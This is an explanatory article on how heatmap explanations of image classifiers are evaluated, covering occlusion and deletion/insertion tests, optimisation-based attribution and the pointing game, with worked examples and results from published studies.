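# Testing whether the features highlighted in visual explanations matter: occlusion tests, the pointing game and feature coverage

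## Heatmaps and the three ways of checking them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "boat", "horse" or "car". Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks. Training sets their millions of weights, and nobody can read the reason for a particular label off those weights. Explanation methods try to supply the reason as a picture. Given a network, an image and a class, an explanation method produces a heatmap: an array that gives each pixel of the image a score for how much it supposedly matters to the network's output. (Papers also write saliency map, attention map or attribution map for the same thing.)

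Dozens of explanation methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score the heatmaps themselves. Three such tests differ in what they take to make a pixel matter. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image and watched how the model's output changed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, checked whether the heatmap's highest point falls on the named object. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, measured how well the heatmap covers a feature they had planted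 in the images.

### From pixels to a score

A convolutional network, the standard design for image classification in the 2010s, passes an image, such as a photograph of a small boat on a lake, through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below, sets negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. This produces a set of feature maps, one grid of responses per filter. The last layer turns the final responses into a class score $S_c$ for each class $c$.

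Scores can take any value. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Converting scores to probabilities makes the probability of each class depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose a network with three classes scores a photograph 4 for boat, 2 for car and 1 for horse, which gives a boat probability of 0.84. If covering a faintly wheel-like shape in the corner lowers the car score to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, the boat probability rises to 0.94, even though the boat score is still 4.

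Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw class score because one can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. Sarpong and Commey also define the output as the score before softmax, whereas Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability. Classifiers for photographs that contain several labelled objects often have no softmax and score each class separately.

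### What the pixel scores mean

In a linear network, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts in every image. Real networks are not linear, so the features that matter change from image to image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ships, where the wheelhouse is the good clue in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another. According to the paper, an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but nobody has one. A heatmap reduces that chain to one number per pixel.

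A heatmap loses some information about how the model computed its score. Suppose that hull and water raise the boat score only when both are present, so that the score is the product $x_1 x_2$, where each factor is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent. Sarpong and Commey work through this function, though not with the boat example. If a method divides up the rise in score starting from an empty picture, hull and water get half each. If it starts from a picture that already has the hull, the water gets all of it. Neither answer is wrong, because a pixel score compares the image, explicitly or implicitly, with another image in which the pixel is different or missing. Much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from their using different comparisons.

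*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) sorts the methods into gradient-based, backpropagation-based, CAM-based and perturbation-based families.

Gradient maps show how much the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and take the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. They expected the pixels with high values to lie on the object. Two later variants reduce the noise in these maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image.

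Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method, runs the network backwards from a chosen activation to the pixels to show the pattern in the image that caused it. Guided backpropagation is closely related. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) traces the difference to the step that sets negative responses to zero. An ordinary gradient pass blocks the units that were negative in the forward pass, deconvolution blocks the values that are negative in the backward pass, and guided backpropagation blocks both and produces the sharpest pictures.

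Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a sum to divide. Each unit's share passes down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The pixel scores $R_p$ then add up to the class score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

A negative $R_p$ means that the pixel is evidence against the class. Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with their test, also works downwards from the output, but it passes down probabilities and uses only connections with non-negative weights.

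A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image. The weights are those that connect each feature map to the class. The method requires a network that averages each feature map just before the output layer. Grad-CAM, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, removes this requirement by averaging the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get the weights. Both methods produce coarse maps, and the CAM grids that Zhang and colleagues scored had only 7 cells along the shorter side.

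Perturbation methods change the input image and measure the effect on the output, without using the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the output falls at each position. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME also hides parts at random, then fits a simple linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as the heatmap.

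### Why looking at the heatmap does not settle it

Viewers tend to approve of a heatmap of the boat photograph if it highlights the boat and disapprove if it highlights the lake. This reaction compares the heatmap with their own idea of a boat, so it doesn't test whether the highlighted area matters to the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into the problem when they studied how a Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in twenty classes. This older type of classifier condenses the statistics of many small patches into one long list of numbers. The one they studied recognised horses about as well as a deep network did, but on certain photographs its LRP heatmap lay mostly on the lower left corner, where there was a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag markedly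 lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse. The researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner.

If another explanation method had produced a crisp outline of the horse for the same photographs, most people would have preferred it, even though it would have been wrong. An odd-looking heatmap is just as hard to judge by eye. Heat in a corner can mean that the classifier uses the corner or that the explanation method is poor, and it took the cutting and pasting to tell which.

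Guided backpropagation is a more worrying case. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random values, and the guided backpropagation maps looked much the same. A map that barely changes when the network loses everything it learned cannot be good evidence of what it learned, however convincing the map looks. Oramas and colleagues, citing the same line of work, note that such maps tend to follow the edges in the image, whichever class they are meant to explain.

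Faithfulness is how accurately a heatmap reflects what the network used. Localisation is how closely the heatmap falls on the object that people have annotated, usually by drawing a box or an outline around it. A faithful heatmap will localise well if the network used only the object, but badly if it used a source tag. Vandersmissen and Oramas make the same distinction between human-relevant and model-relevant pixels, and conclude that accurate localisation does not imply accurate explanation.

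A heatmap's usefulness to people is separate from its faithfulness. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap might be a scatter of specks that no one can read, and people might find an unfaithful one very reassuring. Researchers study usefulness by asking volunteers to grade heatmaps or, more rarely, by giving experts a real task to do using them. Oramas and colleagues designed their test to avoid the subjectivity of user studies, but they still want simple ones alongside it to check that the explanations mean something to their intended users.

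### What should the heatmap of the boat mark?

The example of the boat on the lake is based on a real study. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier and a deep network and compared the heatmaps for the boat pictures in PASCAL VOC. The deep network's heatmaps lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the water below it. The researchers therefore expected the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water. Still, water is real evidence for a boat, much as rail tracks are for a train or tableware is for a dining table, and the same classifier used those cues too.

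Suppose a network falls somewhere between the two. Its boat score is 6 for the whole photograph, 4 with the hull covered, 3 with the water covered, and still 6 with the sky covered. The score therefore depends partly on the water. What would a correct heatmap look like?

An occlusion test, which goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, covers part of the image, such as the part a heatmap marks, and measures how much the network's output changes. A region counts as relevant to the extent that the output depends on it. By that standard, the heatmap should mark the water and, less strongly, the hull, but not the sky.

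In the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel lies on an annotated instance of the named class. This assumes that the pixels that matter for "boat" are those of the boat. A heatmap that peaks well out on the water therefore counts as a miss, even though this network depends most on the water.

Oramas and colleagues measure feature coverage by generating images in which a single known property separates the classes, then computing how far the thresholded heatmap overlaps with the mask of that property. The relevant feature is the discriminative one, whatever makes an image belong to one class and not another. The lake photograph has no such mask, because nobody decided beforehand what would set boats apart from everything else, so the test would require new pictures. If the same hull sat on water in one class and on sand in the other, the heatmap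 for the lake pictures should cover the water. If every picture had water and only the colour of the hull changed from class to class, the heatmap should cover the hull.

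## The case for covering parts of the image and watching the output

An occlusion test checks whether part of an image affects a model's output by covering that part and running the model again. If covering the sky doesn't change the model's score for "boat", the sky didn't matter to that score, even if a heatmap highlights it brightly.

This test identifies evidence by how the network behaves, so nobody has to specify beforehand what the evidence for a boat ought to be. People are not very good at specifying this. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. Marking the whole digit does not explain why a classifier calls it a 3, because an 8 would contain most of the same strokes. Part of the evidence is the blank area on the left, where an 8 would have ink, and a person asked to outline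 the digit would leave that area out. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, distrust hand-drawn boxes for a similar reason, since a network may recognise a car partly by the road.

The test also takes little human labour, because nobody has to draw boxes or outlines on the images. It needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works on any classifier that accepts an image and returns a number.

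### Sliding a grey square across the picture

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network found the object in a photograph or just relied on the surroundings. The network had eight layers, and they had trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network on the whole image $x$ and record the probability $P_c(x)$ of the correct class $c$.
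2. Put a grey square in the top left corner, run the network again and record the new probability.
3. Move the square a fixed number of pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of the row, go back to the left edge and move down by the same amount.
4. Plot the recorded values at the positions of the square.

If $x^{(i,j)}$ is the image with the square in row $i$ and column $j$ of this grid of positions, the drop is

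$$d_c(i,j) = P_c(x) - P_c\big(x^{(i,j)}\big)$$

A large drop means the square covered something the prediction depended on. A negative drop means the network became more confident when the region was covered. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability instead of the drop, which gives the same information because $P_c(x)$ is constant for a given image. They also made a second map showing the most probable label for each position of the square.

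The number of forward passes depends on the size of the square and the step. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image has $(224-32)/8+1 = 25$ positions in each row and column, so the map takes $25 \times 25 = 625$ forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. Halving the step to 4 pixels raises the 625 to 2,401. A gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass. With the 8-pixel step, each pixel away from the borders lies under 16 overlapping squares, and a pixel-by-pixel heatmap has to average the drops in output they cause, so it is always a bit blurred. A smaller square gives a sharper map but may cover too little to change the output.

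Zeiler and Fergus showed results for three photographs. In the first, of a pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. In the second, of a car, the class probability depended most on a wheel. In the third, which contains several objects, the probability depended on the dog. In all three, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the object, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects and not just using the surrounding scene. That conclusion is fair for these three photographs, but it would not hold for the horse classifier that relied on a source tag. The same procedure would have revealed that reliance.

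While the square moved, they also recorded the total activity in one feature map of layer 5, the last convolutional layer. They chose the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. This let them check their deconvolution pictures, because the backward steps of deconvolution are approximations that could distort the pattern shown. Occlusion doesn't depend on those approximations, since it only runs the network forwards. If the pattern is genuine, activity in the feature map should fall when the square covers the place where the pattern appears, and it did.

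The class probability alone could not have served as this check. In the car photograph, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, and the deconvolution picture showed lettering, but the class depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the class depended on the dog. Someone who compared the deconvolution pictures only with the class probability would have judged both pictures wrong. By measuring the feature map's response as well, Zeiler and Fergus could see that the pictures correctly showed what the feature map responded to, and that the class also depended on other feature maps. They took this to validate the rest of their deconvolution pictures, but three photographs, with one feature map tested in each, are weak evidence for that.

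### Masking the same part of five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images to answer a different question: does the network treat the left eye of one dog as the counterpart of the left eye of another? Nothing in its design tells it to. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For each image $i$ they computed the change in the features at layer $l$, $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$, where $x_i^l$ holds the features of the original image and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ those of the masked one. They kept only the signs of these changes and counted how often the signs disagreed between two dogs:

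$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l), \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists differ. A low value means hiding an eye changes the features in the same directions whichever dog it belongs to.

At layer 5, the average disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. At layer 7, the difference nearly vanished, with 0.069 for the right eye and 0.073 for random masks. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds.

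Five images are too few to support much of this. They make only ten pairs, which are not independent because each dog appears in four of them. Even at layer 5, the error ranges for the nose (0.079 ± 0.017) and for random masks (0.107 ± 0.017) overlap. The range for the eyes does not overlap with that for random masks, so the effect is probably real for eyes, at least for dogs looking into a camera. Later researchers took up the idea of comparing features and not just outputs. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) scores a region by how far covering it shifts the network's final features across many randomly altered copies of the image.

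### From one square to an order of removal

Occlusion, as described so far, produces its own heatmap. To evaluate a heatmap from another method, the evaluator has to use that heatmap to decide what to cover.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used a similar test in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to study a network that classifies scenes. They replaced the grey square with an 11-pixel patch of random values and moved it 3 pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 covered copies of each image. (As Grün and colleagues explain, networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square can itself act as a feature.) They used these copies to measure how much of the image single units respond to. Units in the last pooling layer could draw on a region 195 pixels across, but in practice they responded to a region about 72 pixels across.

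In another experiment, researchers removed pieces of an image one at a time, each time choosing the piece whose removal lowered the correct class's score the least, and stopped when the network misclassified the scene. The remaining pieces were roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. When the pieces were hand-labelled objects, the bed remained in 87% of bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

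Samek and colleagues turned removal in sequence into a score for any heatmap. They ignore the actual values in the heatmap and keep only the order, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, from the most relevant location to the least. Then they destroy the locations in that order. Starting from $x^{(0)} = x$, each step applies

$$x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

where $g$ replaces the 9 × 9 pixels around $r_k$ with random values. If the order is good, the class score $f$ collapses early. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how early:

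$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images, and a higher score is better. Samek and colleagues destroyed the first 100 regions, 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections, and repeated the test ten times to average out the effect of the random values. They also ran it with the regions in random order, as a baseline that any useful heatmap has to beat.

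LRP came first on all three collections and deconvolution second. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than the random order, which nobody would have spotted by looking at the heatmaps. The classifier had not trained on SUN397 photographs, and Samek and colleagues think its gradients were unreliable there.

The test does not seem to favour LRP, even though all five researchers behind it also helped invent that method. They argue that the test uses only the order of the pixel scores, which any method can supply, and not LRP's underlying rule that the scores must add up to the class score. AOPC also depends on the classifier. When the researchers tracked it during the training of a single network, it changed with the network's accuracy, so it can rank heatmaps for one network but not compare heatmaps across networks.

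### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues developed the version of the test that most researchers now use. The deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed, starting with those ranked most important in the heatmap. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and plots the probability as pixels are restored in the same order. The score for each curve is the area under it, and a good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The horizontal axis of both curves is the fraction of pixels changed, from 0 to 1.

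Suppose the boat photograph consists of five regions of equal size: water, hull, shore, trees and sky. The network depends most on the water and somewhat less on the hull. Heatmap A ranks the regions in the order just given. Heatmap B puts the hull first, then sky, trees, shore and finally water. Deleting one region at a time might give these boat probabilities:

| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
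|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Each step covers a fifth of the axis. Joining the points with straight lines, the area for A is

$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0.05}{2}\right) = 0.265$$

and the same sum for B gives 0.585. A wins easily. (The formula of Samek and colleagues agrees, with an AOPC of 0.60 for A and 0.33 for B.) In the pointing game the result would be the other way round, because B peaks on the boat and A on the lake.

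Deletion tests which parts of the image are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests which parts are sufficient. If the network needs both hull and water, deleting either one ruins the prediction, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either one is enough, the prediction survives when only one is deleted and returns when only one is restored.

The two curves also favour heatmaps of different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, which it gives as the reason RISE excels at insertion while its own method leads on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because the first deleted images are still close to a real photograph, while its version of insertion starts from a black image. Sarpong and Commey note that both curves depend on the fill. Valois and colleagues have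 a more basic complaint, that the numbers are hard to connect with anything visible in the heatmap. They propose reporting the smallest share of pixels, taken in the heatmap's order, that gives about the same output as the full image. This number can be interpreted without comparing it with a second heatmap's.

The RISE paper compared four methods on ImageNet, including a sliding-window occlusion map in the style of Zeiler and Fergus, made with a 64-pixel square. The occlusion map came last on both the deletion and insertion curves for both networks. On ResNet50, a widely used classifier, it scored 0.142 for deletion and 0.662 for insertion, while RISE, which covers random combinations of regions, scored 0.108 and 0.727. So a map made by covering parts of an image doesn't necessarily do best on a test that also covers parts of the image. The sliding square measures the effect of removing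 one region from an otherwise complete image, whereas the curves depend on the effect of removing many at once. These effects can differ a lot when one feature can make up for the loss of another.

### Searching for the order that scores best

Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so finding the heatmap with the best score means searching over pixel orders, as several methods published in 2026 do.

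Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide an image into 50 regions. The obvious approach is greedy: try each region, keep the one that most improves a combined insertion and deletion score, then try each of the 49 that remain, and so on. This works well but is slow, since every step tests all the regions that are left. PhaseWin tests all of them only now and then, and in between it rechecks a short list of promising ones. On 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a version of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, the methods compared as follows:

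| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |

Greedy search beats RISE by a wide margin with about a third of the forward passes, and PhaseWin halves the number of passes again while giving up a little of that lead. Comparisons now normally include the number of passes. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), which covers another search method, also counts the passes used to find the order separately from those needed to draw the curves.

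In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network that takes an image and outputs the heatmap directly, without a search. The training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. Sorting pixels is all-or-nothing and gives no gradient to learn from, so during training they replace it with a smooth approximation in which a region can be partly in first place and partly in second. Training takes about four and a half hours on four graphics processors for each classifier. Producing a heatmap then takes 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for an earlier method that optimises the curves separately for every image.

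On a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that processes an image as a grid of patches, the learned heatmaps scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion. TIS, the best competitor on insertion, scored 0.142 and 0.638, so the learned heatmaps were better on deletion but worse on insertion. After three extra rounds of optimisation on each test image, they were better on both.

### Is it circular to optimise the score?

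A method that searches for the heatmap with the best insertion curve will find a good curve, which shows that the search works. The curve can't also show whether the heatmap has become a better explanation, because the method has already used it to choose the heatmap. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns which parts of an input to keep. It reports a trial on one photograph of a dog and a cat, and presents the good score only as a sign that the algorithm also works on vision transformers.

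Older methods can have the same circularity. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that plain occlusion gets the best possible result on two published tests. One test removes each feature alone and checks whether the resulting drops in the model's output have the same ranking as the heatmap's values. An occlusion heatmap's values are those drops, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. Zhou and Shah add that anyone can build a test that favors a given explanation method by scoring heatmaps on how closely they resemble that method's output. Winning a test is therefore not evidence that a method is good unless there is an argument that the test measures a desirable property.

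Zhou and Shah nevertheless defend optimisation. They argue that if a low deletion score makes a heatmap good, it makes more sense to search for a heatmap with a low score than to compute one by a rule of thumb and hope it scores well. People accept route planners that minimise the travel time they are judged by. The risk is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it, and Zhou and Shah tested for this. They searched for the best order in which to remove words from film reviews, using a score that combines AOPC with its insertion counterpart. The search reached 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods, and 0.006 for a random order. It also did well on average on measures it had not optimised, and was competitive with existing methods where the researchers knew the right answer. They found no strong evidence that it was exploiting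 quirks of the model.

That is decent evidence for film reviews, which averaged 19 words. But a 224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, and that much freedom can let an optimiser produce stranger results. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion curve directly, pixel by pixel, and got the highest insertion scores of any method they compared, but the heatmaps were noisy fragments. Worse, the same optimisation could make the network predict the target class from an entirely black input, which contains nothing to explain.

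For each image, they switched off the channels (single feature maps) in a late layer that mattered most to the original prediction, one at a time, until its probability fell below half. Then they redrew the insertion curve with those channels still off. If the heatmap had found the evidence behind the original prediction, its score should have fallen sharply, but the directly optimised heatmaps kept 79 to 82% of their score. The selected pixels were producing the right answer by a different route through the network from the one the full photograph had used.

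This is the most serious evidence against the reply, because the score was high and the explanation was wrong. It does not invalidate the whole approach. Zhang and McMillan's remedy still optimises the insertion curve, but blocks any step that would move the network's internal activity further from what it was on the original photograph. They report that this largely prevents wrong explanations from getting high scores and keeps much of the gain. However, the method now needs access to the network's internals, which occlusion was supposed to avoid.

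A simpler precaution is to give the optimiser less freedom. Gu and colleagues let it rearrange only 50 regions. Schinagl and colleagues rank square blocks 8 to 32 pixels wide during training, shift the grid at random and penalise isolated bright spots, because they expect pixel-level training to exploit weaknesses of the classifier. This is plausibly enough, but neither team ran Zhang and McMillan's check.

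Gu and colleagues report mixed results for their heatmaps on measures they had not optimised. One of these is $\mu$-fidelity, which takes random sets of regions and correlates the heatmap's total for each set with the drop in the model's output when that set is removed. On CLIP, greedy search scored 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172. Plain gradient maps scored 0.188, although their insertion score was barely more than half that of greedy search. If the search had simply found better explanations, it should have kept its lead on a measure so close to the one it was optimising.

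Schinagl and colleagues did better here. Their heatmaps ranked first on ROAD, a version of the removal test with a less conspicuous fill, and second on a version that uses the heatmap's values as well as their order. But both tests closely resemble the curves the group had trained on, so these results are only weak evidence.

Their most convincing check used a shortcut they had planted in the training data. They retrained a classifier with a small white circle added to every training photograph of sunglasses, until it correctly labelled every test photograph of sunglasses that had a circle. Then they applied a heatmap network that had been trained only with the original classifier and on images without the circle. At first it marked the usual features of the class. Over up to five rounds of optimising the deletion and insertion scores against the retrained classifier, the heat moved onto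 the circle, which the classifier was known to use. They show this in example images and don't report a success rate.

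## The case for checking whether the heatmap points at the object

A photograph of a boat may also show a horse on the bank and a car behind it. The heatmap for "boat" should differ from the heatmap for "horse", but some explanation methods produce nearly the same heatmap for both. Such a heatmap can't help anyone understand why the boat score is high.

Zhang and colleagues designed the pointing game to compare how well different heatmaps pick out a named class in a crowded scene, which they called "spatial selectiveness". They did not claim that the game measures faithfulness, although some later papers use it that way.

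The pointing game does not alter the photograph, so the network sees only real images. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) object in *The Weighting Game* that removal tests put unnatural patches into the image, which can distort the results, and tend to need more computation. The pointing game needs one heatmap per class and the position of one pixel. Someone has to mark the objects first, but several large collections of photographs already include boxes or outlines.

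### The rules

One round of the game goes like this:

1. Take a photograph and a class that annotators have marked in it, such as "boat". The class comes from the annotation, whether or not the classifier would have predicted it.
2. Compute the heatmap for that class, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and find its highest pixel.
3. Count a hit if that pixel lies on any marked boat, or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.

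The accuracy for class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \frac{\mathrm{Hits}_c}{\mathrm{Hits}_c + \mathrm{Misses}_c}$$

and the final score is the mean over all classes. Rare classes therefore count as much as common ones. If a method hits 900 of 1,000 people but only 5 of 10 boats, it scores 70%, even though about 90% of its peaks were hits.

Using only the highest pixel makes very different heatmaps comparable. Some methods produce smooth blobs and others scattered specks, and their values have no common scale. Rescaling a heatmap doesn't move its peak, and nobody has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. The heatmap also doesn't have to match the object's full outline, which is fair because the network may recognise a boat by its mast alone.

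Zhang and colleagues slightly blurred the gradient, deconvolution and LRP maps, which are noisy at the level of single pixels, and used held-out images to choose the layer from which to take their own heatmaps. They added the 15-pixel tolerance because the class activation maps are coarse, with cells 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The tolerance is about half a cell. It makes little difference for a large boat, but it turns a remote control 20 pixels square into a target 50 pixels square, with more than six times the area.

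They ran the pointing game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07), which have boxes around the objects, and on 40,137 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, which have outlines around objects from 80 classes. Since the game is trivial when one object fills the picture, they also reported results for a difficult subset. A photograph counts as difficult for a class if objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

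Zhang and colleagues took three networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the output layer, using labels that name the classes in a photograph but not their positions. A high score is therefore impressive. To hit a small object among several others, the network must have picked it out without being trained on its position, and the explanation method must have correctly shown what the network picked out. A miss is harder to interpret, because either the network or the explanation method could have failed.

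### Excitation Backprop and its contrastive form

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Excitation Backprop, starts with a probability of 1 at the output for the chosen class. On the way down, a unit $a_i$ passes to each input $a_j$ the share

$$P(a_j \mid a_i) = \frac{\hat{a}_j\, w_{ji}}{\sum_{k:\, w_{ki} \ge 0} \hat{a}_k\, w_{ki}}$$

where $\hat{a}_j$ is the response of the input and $w_{ji}$ the weight of the connection. Inputs with negative weights get nothing. If a unit has three inputs with responses 2, 1 and 3 and weights 3, 2 and −1, the first gets 6/8 of its probability, the second 2/8 and the third none.

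The plain version is not very selective, because different classes rely on many of the same units. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. The contrastive version adds an imaginary output, "non-elephant", whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. It subtracts the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map and keeps only the positive values.

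Suppose that in the photograph with the boat and the horse, the map for "boat" puts 0.45 of the probability on the boat, 0.40 on the horse and 0.15 elsewhere. The map for "non-boat" puts 0.15 on the boat, 0.70 on the horse and 0.15 elsewhere. Subtracting the second map from the first gives 0.30 for the boat, −0.30 for the horse and 0 elsewhere, so only the boat remains highlighted.

### Results on VOC07 and COCO

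With GoogleNet, the network on which most methods did best, the mean accuracies in percent were:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
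| Excitation Backprop, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row is a baseline that always points at the middle of the picture. It does so well on VOC07 that deconvolution beats it by only 5 points. VOC07's difficult subset and COCO separate the methods better. The contrastive maps beat the baseline by 16 points on all of VOC07 and by 30 on the difficult subset. They are the best in 69 of the 80 COCO classes, especially for small things such as remotes, ties and baseball bats.

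Much of this lead comes from the contrast. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to deconvolution, its score on the difficult VOC07 photographs rose from 49.4 to 67.7, well above the 60.4 of the plain version of their own method. Class activation maps gained nothing, because their map for "non-boat" is the map for "boat" with the signs reversed, and subtracting it leaves the peak where it was. The subtraction can also lower the score. When the researchers left out the division in the formula for Excitation Backprop, the contrastive score on the same photographs fell from 72.3 to 41.6, just below the 42.6 for pointing at the centre. Computing the two maps separately and scaling each to the same total before subtracting gave 58.1, still below the plain version. Removing what a class shares with its opposite can therefore raise the score a great deal, as one would expect if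 the game measures selectiveness, but only if the method computes the two maps suitably.

The deconvolution row probably shows results for guided backpropagation, because Zhang and colleagues used an improved version of deconvolution from the paper that introduced guided backpropagation. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reran the pointing game with new code and listed the two methods separately. On VOC07 with VGG16, another network from the original study, guided backpropagation scored 75.9 overall and 53.0 on the difficult photographs, almost the same as the 75.5 and 52.8 that Zhang and colleagues reported for deconvolution on that network. Ordinary deconvolution scored 67.5 and 44.2, about as good as pointing at the centre.

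The new code reproduced the contrastive results on VGG16 to within half a point. With the same network, the contrastive maps scored 79.9 on VOC07, while three newer methods (Grad-CAM, RISE and the paper's own) scored between 86.6 and 88.0. On ResNet50, a deeper network, the contrastive maps scored about the same as Grad-CAM (90.7 and 90.4) and higher than the other two. Because the ranking changed with the network, a comparison of explanation methods on one network may not hold on another.

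The replay also showed that the pointing game sometimes needs more post-processing than promised. The paper's own method produces masks that mark each pixel as either in or out, so no single pixel scores highest. To use the pointing game, the researchers had to add up masks of several sizes and blur the result. Methods that give a whole region the same score have a milder version of this problem, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the rule for breaking ties can change the results a good deal.

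Some misses come from objects that usually appear together. The contrastive map for "sink" pointed at the faucet, and the one for "skis" pointed at the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues count these as failures of the network's attention, although a faucet is good evidence for a sink.

### Good at pointing, bad at drawing boxes

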